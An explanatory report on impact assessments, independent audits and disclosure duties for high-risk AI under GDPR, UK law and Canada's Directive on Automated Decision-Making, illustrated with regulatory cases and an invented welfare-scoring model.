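# Impact assessments, independent audits and pre-launch disclosure for high-risk AI in Canada, the UK, South Korea and the EU

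## What impact assessments, audits and disclosure duties are

Banks, employers, hospitals and government offices use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a hospital bed or a welfare payment. The people affected usually cannot see how the system works and may not know it exists. Since 2018, lawmakers in Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the European Union have responded by placing duties on organisations that build or use these systems.

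Most of these duties rely on one of three instruments. An impact assessment is a structured written analysis, usually by the organisation responsible for a system, of whom the system could harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. In an independent audit, a party that neither built nor uses the system examines it against stated criteria. Pre-launch disclosure is a duty to tell the public, the people affected or a regulator about a system before anyone sells or uses it.

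People use "audit" and "impact assessment" loosely. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the British non-profits the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, found that "audit" could mean a narrow test for one suspected bias or a broad inspection of legal compliance, and that "impact assessment" could mean a forecast made before launch or a study of effects afterwards. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a law that mentions an "audit" may mean only a self-assessment, which the system's developer or user carries out on itself. A company can therefore advertise an audit whether it checked itself or let an outsider inspect its files.

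### A model that scores benefit claims

In an invented example, a company sells a national welfare agency a model that scores applications for a disability benefit from 0 to 100. The company trained the model on the agency's past decisions. A caseworker opens a file, sees the score, reads as much of the evidence as time allows, and decides.

The most obvious harm is wrongful refusal, where a person who cannot work gets a low score, the caseworker accepts it, and the person cannot pay the rent. Errors may also fall unequally. Suppose that 10,000 people who qualify for the benefit apply, 9,000 with physical conditions and 1,000 with psychiatric ones, and that the model wrongly marks down 5% of the physical cases and 20% of the psychiatric cases. That makes 450 and 200 mistakes respectively, and a buyer who saw only the overall error rate of 6.5% would miss the fourfold difference between the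 groups. A claimant whose refusal letter says only that her score was 34 also does not know which medical report to send with her appeal.

Knowing that a caseworker makes the decision is not enough to judge how a risk score affects it. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing a risk score to the staff who screen calls about children's welfare and choose which families to investigate. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK describe a 2018 evaluation in which Stanford researchers compared outcomes before and after the change. Accuracy improved moderately in the cases that screeners sent for investigation and fell slightly in the cases they set aside, and the researchers found no large or consistent differences between racial groups. These results depend on how staff used the score, so testing the model on its own could not have produced them.

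### What each instrument can reveal

An impact assessment can draw on information that isn't in a model's outputs. The welfare agency's own staff know why it wants the model, how many minutes a caseworker will have per file, and whether the old decisions were any good. They can also ask whether to use a model at all before the agency commits to one. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Selbst distinguishes two aims: to make builders think about harm early, when changes are easier, and to leave a record from which regulators can learn. Selbst expects the profit motive and fear of liability to weaken the early thinking, at least in the short term, but has more hope for the record, which is useful even when compliance is patchy. An assessment made before launch is still a forecast, usually written by people who want the project to go ahead.

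An audit can replace the forecast with a measurement. The auditor of the benefit model could run it on several thousand closed files, compare the scores with decisions that a medical panel has rechecked, and count the errors for each kind of disability. In the best-known example, the "Gender Shades" study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran labelled photographs through three commercial facial-analysis systems. All three misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women most often. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test a year later, the error rates for that group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Publicly naming the three companies and the competition between them probably both helped.

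Such a test can miss problems the auditor did not look for, so a model that treats men and women alike may still fail people with psychiatric conditions. The vendors' response to Gender Shades is also not typical. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic audit studies along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and concluded that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors want.

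Disclosure involves no analysis, and is valuable because it reaches people whom the organisation did not consult. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) describes how the New Orleans police received a free analytics platform from the data company Palantir. The gift was less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. After a journalist revealed the agreement, the mayor's office declined to renew it, although nothing had changed except that people now knew about it.

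Disability claimants would likewise learn from a notice on a website that a score exists, so they or their lawyers could ask for it, but they could not use the notice to calculate an error rate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone is not enough for the most capable AI models, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

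### Who checks, and when

The company that built the benefit model, the agency that bought it, or an outsider could check it. The company knows the training data and the code. The agency knows the claimants and the caseworkers but may have no right to look inside the model. An outsider has no stake in the sale but often has no access to the model either.

Auditors call these first-, second- and third-party checks, but "second-party" has more than one meaning. In ordinary quality management it means a customer's inspection of a supplier, while in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) it means an audit by a contractor whom the developer pays. Birhane and colleagues instead call any auditor with a contractual tie to the audited company "internal", including the "independent auditors" whom EU law requires large online platforms to hire.

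The dispute over labels reflects a trade-off. An external audit "adds independence and loses access", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that outsiders without a contract often have to rely on public information. An in-house team can read all the files, but others have less reason to trust its findings. A law can ease the problem by giving external auditors a right to see the files, but it has to do so expressly. When organisations are free to choose, they mostly don't use external auditors. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

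Timing involves a second trade-off. Before launch, the agency has not yet signed the contract and can easily act on a bad finding, but there are no live decisions to measure. After launch there are many, but some of them are wrong. Wrongful refusals would come to light mainly when claimants win appeals months later, and many people never appeal. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns that an external audit held only after deployment can delay repairs while the harm spreads.

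A clean result before launch can also soon go out of date, because the company updates the model, the agency changes its form, or a new illness appears in the files. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion about a fast-changing AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. For a benefit model that the company retrains once a year, an annual check might be enough.

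### The older practices behind them

The impact assessment comes from the environmental impact statement, which US federal agencies have had to write since 1970 before taking an action that significantly affects the environment. Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, a US research group, applied the idea to algorithms and combined it with audits and disclosure. Under their proposal, before acquiring a system, a public agency would disclose it, assess it, and plan how outside researchers could examine it later. The public could comment and challenge. Canada's government adopted the recommendation in a narrower form, as a scored questionnaire.

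*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes how piecemeal environmental impact statements turned into justifications for projects, although the duty to answer every public comment did give outsiders some influence. The law also lets an agency go ahead with a damaging project once it has properly described the damage. The US Supreme Court called the law "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in a 2025 opinion about a railway in Utah, excerpted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

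Independent audit comes from finance. After the crash of 1929, US senators considered sending government auditors into companies but settled for private accountants hired by the companies. At the hearings, a senator asked the profession's spokesman who audited the accountants, and he answered, "Our conscience." *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a speech by an official of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), recounts the exchange and gives a personal account of why conscience was not enough. For 25 years accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and the reviews never produced an adverse or qualified report on a major firm. Arthur Andersen passed even after its client Enron had revealed its accounting errors. In 2002 Congress set up the PCAOB as an independent board to inspect auditors.

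*Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) examined decades of annual reports and found that most public companies already had audits before 1934. The Act's audit mandate may therefore have changed less than its reputation suggests. Companies had commercial reasons to want audits. Welfare claimants cannot switch to another agency, so there is less reason to expect the benefit model's owners to seek audits voluntarily.

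The EU AI Act borrows from product safety the idea of checking a product before it goes on sale. A manufacturer of toys or medical devices must show that a product meets EU rules before putting the CE mark on it, and the mark covers the product as it was when it went on sale. According to the European Union's *CE marking* guidance, some rules allow the manufacturer to assess the product alone, while others, typically for higher-risk goods, require a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by an EU country. The manufacturer can follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that set out the legal requirements in detail. Under the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance, it can instead prove compliance another way, with more paperwork.

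### Five design choices

Each of these older regimes rests on five choices, and so does any duty to check an AI system.

| Choice | Environmental statement (US) | Financial audit (US) | CE marking (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A federal action with significant environmental effects | Public trading in a company's securities | A product that specific EU rules cover |
| Who carries it out | The agency planning the action | An accounting firm that the company hires | The manufacturer or, for some products, a notified body |
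| Against what criteria | An open-ended account of effects and alternatives | Accounting and auditing standards | Legal requirements, often through harmonised standards |
| Who sees the result | The public | Investors and the regulator | Buyers see the mark; authorities can demand the file |
| What follows from failure | The agency must complete the statement, but may then proceed | The auditor can withhold a clean opinion; the regulator can investigate | No lawful sale |

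A lawmaker can make a duty ineffective at any of the five. For the benefit model, the first to check is the trigger. A law that covers only fully automated decisions would not apply to the model, because a caseworker signs each decision, even if that caseworker has forty files a day and follows the score nearly every time.

Someone has to choose and pay whoever does the checking. Selbst doubts that a market of private assessors would remove the conflict of interest, because assessors would get their work from the firms they assess and would depend on a reputation for being friendly to those firms.

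Criteria can range from a loose list of principles to a specific number. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, regulators treat it as a sign of discrimination if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Applied to disability claims, this rule could mislead. If 60% of physical applicants and 40% of psychiatric applicants truly qualify, a model that made no mistakes would approve them at those rates. The psychiatric approval rate would then be 67% of the physical rate, so the model would fail the four-fifths rule, though it would pass a test of equal error rates. The result in this example depends on the choice of criterion, and the field has not agreed on one. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* counted more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 different qualities.

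Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summaries or redacted versions to everyone else. This is a sensible compromise to protect trade secrets, but it does little for the woman with the score of 34. She needs the reasons for her own refusal, and a summary would only describe how the model performs on average.

The last choice, what must happen after the findings, is the easiest to leave unspecified. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-matching software used in forensics, counts an exercise as an audit only if the audited organisation has to answer for the findings. Otherwise the exercise can become "audit washing", in which a badly designed audit lends credibility to a defective system. Suppose an auditor reports that the benefit model fails psychiatric claimants four times as often as others.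 A regulator might then suspend the model, order the company to retrain it, or impose a fine. If no one has to act, the claimants are no better off, but the agency can still truthfully say that an auditor has examined the model.

The main laws and policies, by date:

- 2018: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applied in the UK
- 2019: Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making
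- 2021: the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard
- 2022: Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that later lapsed
- 2022: the EU's Digital Services Act
- 2023: enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144
- 2024: the EU's AI Act
- December 2024: South Korea's AI Basic Act

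## Data protection assessments in the EU and UK, from 2018

Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, an organisation must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. This is the oldest of the European duties in this report. It applies to risky uses of personal data in general, including most AI systems that score or sort people. The UK kept Article 35 in its own version of the law, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU.

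### What Article 35 requires

The duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A company that only handles data on the controller's instructions is a processor and has no such duty of its own.

The controller first considers whether its plan is likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms", particularly if it involves new technology. Article 35, *Data protection impact assessment*, requires an assessment for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, for large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records, and for large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators add their own cases.

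The assessment must contain at least:

- a systematic description of what the controller will do with the data, and why
- a judgement on whether this is necessary and proportionate to the purpose
- an assessment of the risks to the people concerned
- the measures that will reduce those risks

If a controller has a data protection officer, as public authorities must, it has to ask for the officer's advice on the assessment. Managers may not tell the officer what to conclude, but the controller can go ahead against the officer's advice. Where appropriate, the controller should also ask the people affected for their views.

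Article 36 also requires the controller to consult the regulator before starting if the assessment shows that a high risk will remain despite the planned measures. The regulator then has up to eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice, and it can also forbid the project. But the controller rates the risk itself, and if it rates the remaining risk as "medium", it does not have to consult the regulator.

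Neither article requires the controller to publish anything, although UK government bodies publish separate records of some of their algorithms. In the EU, a breach of either article can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The benefit model under Article 35

A welfare agency that uses a model to score disability claims is the controller. Article 35 of the GDPR requires it to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) on two separate grounds. The agency bases decisions with legal effects, such as refusing a benefit, on automated evaluation, and it processes large amounts of health data. The first ground applies even when a caseworker makes the final decision.

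To write the assessment, the agency would list the data the model uses, who sees the score and how long the agency keeps it. It would have to consider whether a simple checklist could do the same job with less medical information. It would then assess the risks to people's "rights and freedoms". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interpreted that phrase to include every right in the European Convention on Human Rights in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) on a Snapchat chatbot. The agency should therefore consider discrimination as well as leaks of medical files.

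The agency's hardest problem is the gap between the model's error rates for physical and psychiatric conditions. *DPIAs*, a chapter of the ICO's March 2026 report on automated recruitment, advises organisations to explain any margins of error that could make a system unfair. Article 35 sets no maximum error rate and does not prescribe a test for each group. An agency might write "risk of inaccurate scores: medium" without ever measuring the gap, promise staff training and launch. A more careful agency would measure the gap, have a second caseworker check every low psychiatric score, and consult the regulator if the risk still looked high. In an EU country, it could also reuse much of this work in the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment.

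### Facial recognition in Cardiff

South Wales Police used a system called AFR Locate to compare faces on live CCTV with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, who lived in the area, challenged two Cardiff deployments in court, one on a shopping street in December 2017 and one at an arena in March 2018. The police had written a DPIA under section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which applies the same duty to law enforcement.

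Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019. On the DPIA, the judges asked only whether the police had approached the task on a "demonstrably false" footing or in a way that was "clearly lacking". This generous test allows an organisation to reach a conclusion that a judge would not share.

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) judgment reversed part of that result. Bridges's lawyers and the Information Commissioner, who had joined the case, criticised the assessment on many points, and the judges thought some of the criticism unfair. The police had described how the system worked, accepted that people might find it intrusive, and openly stated that they meant to process as many faces as possible. But they had wrongly concluded that the system respected the right to private life. The court held that it did not, because officers had too much discretion over whom to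 put on the watchlist and where to point the cameras. The court therefore found that the police had not properly assessed the risks or the measures needed.

Bridges is often cited as proof that courts will scrutinise DPIAs, which is true up to a point. The judges first found a legal fault in the scheme, and found the assessment deficient as a result. They did not decide whether the police should have covered racial and gender bias in the DPIA, because that complaint lay outside the ground of appeal. In its order, the court upheld a separate ground about the public sector equality duty, which requires authorities to have due regard to eliminating discrimination.

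### Snap's five assessments

The ICO's case against Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, was about the DPIA itself. Snap began considering a chatbot in January 2023. Its first DPIA was dated 24 February, three days before the company launched the chatbot, My AI, to paying subscribers. All UK users had access from 19 April. My AI sends users' messages to a language model made by OpenAI.

When the ICO informally asked for the DPIA, Snap replied that it "was not minded to share it at this stage". The ICO had to issue a formal notice, and then press for unredacted copies, before it had all four versions that existed by June. In each version, Snap had rated harm to users aged 13 to 17 as "probable" and "significant", recorded the remaining risk as "high", and marked it "accepted". Because Snap had itself recorded a high remaining risk, it should have consulted the ICO before launch, but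 it had not done so.

In October 2023 the ICO proposed, in a preliminary notice, to make Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI until the company produced an adequate assessment. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not clearly described how it used data for advertising, had not examined the risks of handling sensitive data on a large scale, and had identified no extra measures for teenagers before either launch, although Snap had written that the risks to them were "compounded".

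Snap delivered a fifth version of its assessment on 22 November. It traced the data step by step through OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements, and analysed seven risks and the alternatives Snap had rejected. It also checked My AI against all 15 principles of the ICO's design code for children. Snap said the "high" rating was a recording error. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that the company had settled on "medium" at meetings just before the launch, and that nobody had noticed the wrong entry as it was carried from one version to the next. The ICO observed that a process Snap called rigorous had repeated an important error four times, but it accepted the explanation.

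That removed the charge of failing to consult, and the fifth version of Snap's assessment, produced almost nine months after the first launch, met Article 35. The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 without a fine or an order. In its announcement, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), it told industry to deal with these risks before bringing products to market.

Under this pressure, Snap rewrote the notice that people see when they first use My AI and gave parents a switch to turn the chatbot off on a teenager's account. It is unclear whether these changes made teenagers safer. The ICO expressly declined to endorse Snap's reasoning, including its belief that people would be "more tentative" with a chatbot than with a search engine, and did not examine whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law.

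### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) gives a better view of ordinary practice than court cases and investigations, which involve systems that someone already suspects. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the regulator audited companies that develop or supply AI for finding, screening and selecting job applicants. The companies took part voluntarily. Auditors read their design documents and interviewed their technical staff, which gave them better access than outsiders usually have.

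The ICO's audits produced 296 recommendations, of which the companies accepted 97% in full and 3% in part. These figures don't show whether the companies carried out the recommendations, although the ICO followed up with some where serious risks were outstanding. Companies that volunteer for an audit are also probably more cooperative than those that don't.

Most of the companies had completed a DPIA before using their tool on personal data, but some had written theirs afterwards or shortly before the auditors came. Many did not seriously consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and almost no company had consulted the public. One maker of game-based tests had left questions unfinished and described risks to itself instead of to candidates. It had not reviewed its DPIA since 2019, despite several significant changes to the tool.

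The auditors also found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender or ethnicity, sometimes from just a name. Several suppliers had wrongly called themselves processors, and some had tried to pass all responsibility to their customers. The ICO considers a supplier a controller if it uses customers' data to develop a central model for all of them. The company behind the benefit model would therefore need its own DPIA if it used one agency's files to build a product for others.

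Employers, who buy these tools, did worse. In its March 2026 report, the ICO described assessments that managers had signed off with the risk sections blank. At one company, a single member of the legal team had written, reviewed and approved the DPIA. Another employer used a chatbot to interview applicants and decide automatically who got through. It recorded the remaining risk as "very high" but took no measures to reduce it and never consulted the ICO, although Article 36 requires consultation in such cases. The ICO called both cases non-compliant, but in the report's *Key findings* it said that it would not identify employers and had not examined whether any candidate suffered harm.

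### Fines and orders in 2025 and 2026

Spain has gone furthest in punishing a poor assessment. Its data protection agency fined Aena, the national airport operator, €10,043,002 over facial recognition at boarding. The official gazette, BOE (2026), lists a breach of Article 35 as the only ground. The law firm CMS calls it Spain's largest data protection fine to date and says Aena's DPIA failed to show that the system was necessary and proportionate. The agency also temporarily suspended the biometric processing. Aena (2025) replied that the alleged breach was only of a "formal" obligation, called the fine disproportionate and said it would go to court.

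The same agency fined FC Barcelona €500,000 for a deficient DPIA, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*. The club had collected biometric data in 2023 while updating the records of about 143,000 members.

An Irish case is closer to the benefit model, because the controller was a welfare department. In June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission reprimanded the Department of Social Protection and fined it €550,000 for using facial matching to register people for a public services card. The department had nine months to find a valid legal basis or stop, according to the commission's *Inquiry concerning the Department of Social Protection* (2025). One of several failings was a weak DPIA, which lacked critical details about the nature and scope of the processing, as Biometric Update's *Irish govt fined €550K over biometric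 data compliance, ordered to address deficiencies* reported. The inquiry took almost four years, and a month after the decision the department went to the High Court to overturn it, according to Irish Legal News' *Department of Social Protection to fight GDPR ruling in court*.

In the UK, the ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million for failures over children's data. The DPO Centre's *The DPIA* (2026) reports that one failure was having no DPIA on risks to children before January 2025. The case concerned age checks and had little to do with AI. The compliance company GRC Solutions reports that Italy fined the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000 for a long list of breaches, including DPIA failings.

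### Does a private assessment check anything?

A controller writes its own data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and does not have to publish it. According to the recruitment findings, employers left out the risks, skipped the data protection officer's advice and approved their own assessments, and apparently nothing happened until the ICO asked to see them. When a regulator does review a DPIA, it mostly checks whether the controller reasoned properly and may leave the conclusion alone, as the ICO did with Snap.

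Defenders of data protection assessments usually argue that a written assessment gives courts and regulators something to examine. They are right, and this is an important benefit. The Spanish agency could fine Aena and suspend its system without proving that facial recognition had hurt any passenger. The ICO's case that Snap should have consulted it rested on Snap's own entry of "high" in its assessment. If the law had required proof of harm, regulators could have acted only much later, if at all.

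But this defence works only for systems that have already attracted attention. It also gives companies a bad incentive, since a company that studied the Snap case could decide to write "medium" the first time. The welfare agency has a similar reason not to measure its psychiatric error rate, because a high figure in its own files would help anyone who sued.

Outsiders can sometimes obtain a public body's assessment through freedom of information law, but they may have to challenge a refusal. A Spanish citizen asked Aena for its assessment in August 2022, while the operator was introducing facial recognition. Aena refused, saying it was still drafting the document, according to *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), a ruling by Spain's transparency council, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno. If Aena had been required to publish even a summary, the public could have seen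 that it was introducing the system without a finished assessment. On the present evidence, the DPIA gives investigators a useful record but does little to check an organisation that is not under investigation.

### Changes to the rules since 2025

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's restrictions on fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 of the GDPR allows such decisions only with explicit consent, under legal authority or where a contract requires them. Since the reform took effect on 5 February 2026, organisations in the UK may generally make them if they provide safeguards, which include telling people and letting them contest the outcome before a human. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from general prohibition to a more permissive system, and notes that it does not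 apply retroactively.

The ICO explains that the old restrictions still apply where a decision relies even partly on sensitive data. If the agency removed its caseworkers, a disability model that uses medical evidence would therefore stay under the stricter rule, but a model that used only income and rent would not. Even if the agency kept its caseworkers, the model might in effect be making the decisions. The ICO suspects that some employers let tools they describe as decision support decide for them, and a caseworker with forty files a day might do the same. Parliament kept the DPIA duty, and in July 2026 the UK text of *Data protection impact assessment* still had its original wording on when a DPIA is required.

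The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR through a "Digital Omnibus", separate from its proposal to delay parts of the AI Act. Organisations would still have to assess likely high risks under Article 35. Each country's regulator now draws up its own list of uses that need a DPIA. Under the proposal, the European Data Protection Board, in which the national regulators sit, would instead prepare EU-wide lists of uses that do and do not need one, with a common template and method, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* reports that the regulators welcome this but want the Board to have the final say over the lists.

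A template might prevent some of the blank risk sections that the ICO found in Britain, though it could equally encourage box-ticking. In late May, governments were still negotiating the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). In July, the digital rights network EDRi was still urging changes to the draft in its *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026), and Article 35 remained unamended.

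## Canada's questionnaire for federal departments, from 2019

Unlike the GDPR, Canada's federal rules require departments to publish their assessments. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), and release the results before it uses an automated system to help decide people's cases. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, which determines how much outside review, explanation and human involvement the department must provide.

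The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that sets the rules for running the federal government, and the Secretariat is its staff. The Directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. It binds officials but has no direct force over companies. A bill that would have regulated private developers lapsed. But a department that buys a proprietary system must keep the government's right to test the software and to let outsiders audit it. On paper, this solves the lack of access that hampers most external auditors.

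### Which systems it covers

The Directive applies when a system makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that an official takes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives applications for benefits as an example. A system is covered even if it only produces a score, summary or recommendation for an officer who makes the decision. The benefit model therefore falls under the Directive even though a caseworker signs every decision, and describing it as decision support would not exempt it.

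The Directive applies regardless of the technology used. A set of hand-written rules counts if it replaces or assists someone's judgement, but a program that only checks whether an applicant is 18, as the regulations require, does not. The Directive also excludes chatbots that point people to a government website, spam filters and research, but it covers a pilot as soon as its outputs affect real people.

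The Directive covers about 97 federal institutions, with some large gaps. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the statute that created it. The armed forces are also exempt, although the defence department is covered. National security systems are exempt, though the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. A department can also ask an internal review board for an exception.

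Systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt until someone significantly modifies them. Routine retraining does not count as a significant modification if the model still works in much the same way. If the agency retrained the benefit model every year, the retraining might never trigger a new assessment, but the agency would still have to review the existing one on a schedule.

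### How the scoring works

A department completes the AIA at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch, when it checks that the answers describe the system it built. It publishes the second version on the government's open data portal in English and French. In May 2026 the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce the risk. The table shows the points available, with invented scores for the benefit model in the last column.

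| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Benefit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** | **96** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | 58 |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** | **62** |

The department adds up its risk points and expresses them as a percentage of 169. A system that scores 25% or less is level I, for decisions with hardly any impact. Level II (moderate) runs up to 50%, level III (high) up to 75%, and level IV (very high) covers anything above that.

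Before working out the percentage, the department deducts 15% from its risk points if its mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum. The maximum is 77, so a department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the reduction.

The benefit model has 96 of a possible 169 risk points, or 56.8%, which would put it at level III. But the agency has 62 mitigation points, the minimum for a reduction, so it multiplies 96 by 0.85 and gets 81.6. That is 48.3% of the maximum, which lowers the model to level II.

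The reduction can move any system with a risk score between about 51% and 59% from level III to level II. It can also move a system from level IV to level III if its risk score is no higher than about 88%.

There is a good argument for rewarding mitigation. A department that tests for bias, keeps an audit trail and sets up an appeals process has probably made its system safer, and the prospect of lighter duties gives it a reason to do so. But an all-or-nothing threshold is a crude way to reward mitigation. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could consult nobody, collect 62 of the other 67 points and still get the full reduction.

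Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. On risk questions, however, it can make a system look safer than it is, because a department that knows little about its vendor's model gets the same score as one that investigated and found the safest possible answer.

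During the review that led to the 2023 amendments, the Secretariat's consultation report, *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, listed AIA scoring among the issues to consider in future. The official tool still included the 15% reduction in May 2026.

### What each level requires

These are the main duties in the 2023 text of the Directive. The deputy head is the most senior official in a department.

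| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published details of how the system works | Same as level III |
| Explanation | General explanation published | Individual explanation with every refusal | Same as level II | Same as level II |
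| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

At every level, the department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, test the data and the model for bias before launch, monitor the results afterwards, and offer people any means of appeal the law provides. It must also publish information on whether the system is meeting its objectives.

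The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the latest amendments, proposed stricter rules for lower-impact systems. It would extend the notice requirement to level I systems and require an assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of the programme, to approve systems at levels I and II. The draft did not change the number of reviewers or the rule on human decisions.

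When the benefit model drops from level III to level II, the agency no longer needs a human to make the final decision, so it could let the model refuse claims by itself. The deputy head no longer has to approve the system. The agency can publish a simpler notice and, under the 2023 text, give its staff documentation instead of a training course. One extra mitigation point has removed or eased these duties, even though the model's error rate is still four times as high for psychiatric claims as for physical ones.

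The agency must still have at least one outside expert review the system, and it must still give an individual explanation to anyone it refuses. Under the 2024 draft, the explanation would include the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it. The claimant with a score of 34 could then learn which part of her file had counted against her, and perhaps which medical report to send with her appeal.

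Requiring a human decision-maker at levels III and IV is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a caseworker who signs whatever the model outputs still satisfies the rule. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, of the Secretariat's own policy staff, warn of automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's output as objective.

### Peer review

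Peer review is the Directive's closest equivalent to an independent audit. The reviewers can be government experts, academics, researchers from non-governmental organisations or paid contractors. At level IV, federal experts can come only from a few specialist bodies, such as the national statistics office. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, first released in January 2025, recommends several experts even where the Directive requires only one, because few people can judge both the statistics and the ethics.

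The reviewer first checks the AIA answers, such as those behind the benefit agency's 62 points, against the evidence. If they don't match, the review should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies, since a wrong score leads to the wrong set of duties. The reviewer then looks at data quality, fairness, privacy, security, the choice of model and the plans for managing risk. The guide suggests allowing one to three months.

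A department may pay its reviewer, which the guide treats as a possible conflict of interest. The guide also advises departments to pick someone from outside and to avoid reviewing each other's systems in exchange. These precautions are sensible, but the department that wants to launch the system still chooses who reviews it.

The reviewer also does not have to repeat the department's tests. Under the guide, the reviewer critically assesses the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", with access to the model where possible. A reviewer of the benefit model could therefore read the agency's bias report and find it well written without running the model on any closed files. If the agency had compared men with women but not psychiatric with physical claims, a good reviewer might notice the omission but would not have the missing error rate.

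The final report separates major issues, which often call for substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The assistant deputy minister considers the report and the project team's response before launch, but the reviewer has no veto. The department must publish the report or a plain-language summary before launch. Publishing its response is optional, so the public may learn of the reviewer's criticisms but not what the department did about them.

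Before the 2023 amendments, departments did not have to publish anything about their reviews, which Bitar and colleagues called a missed opportunity. For the Directive's first four years, outsiders therefore had no assured way to find out what reviewers had said or whether a department had listened.

### The amendments of 2021, 2023 and 2025

The original Directive called for a review every six months, on the grounds that AI was changing quickly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) still had that schedule, although it was unworkable by then. The amendments from the first review, which clarified the requirements and strengthened those on transparency and quality, took more than 18 months to finalise. According to Bitar and colleagues, the small team in charge was almost always reviewing the Directive, which left less time to help departments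 comply.

The 2023 amendments dealt with more serious gaps. The Directive had covered only services to the public, so it did not protect government employees or job applicants. Journalists had reported that the government was using automated assessments to shortlist candidates for executive posts, in a campaign to improve diversity. The amendments extended the rules to internal services such as hiring, performance management and security screening.

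The old wording also referred to systems that "recommend or make" a decision. Some officials thought this exempted tools with a smaller role, although the Directive was meant to include any system that could influence the outcome. The new text covers systems that make a decision "or a related assessment about a client", so a system that only produces a score now clearly counts.

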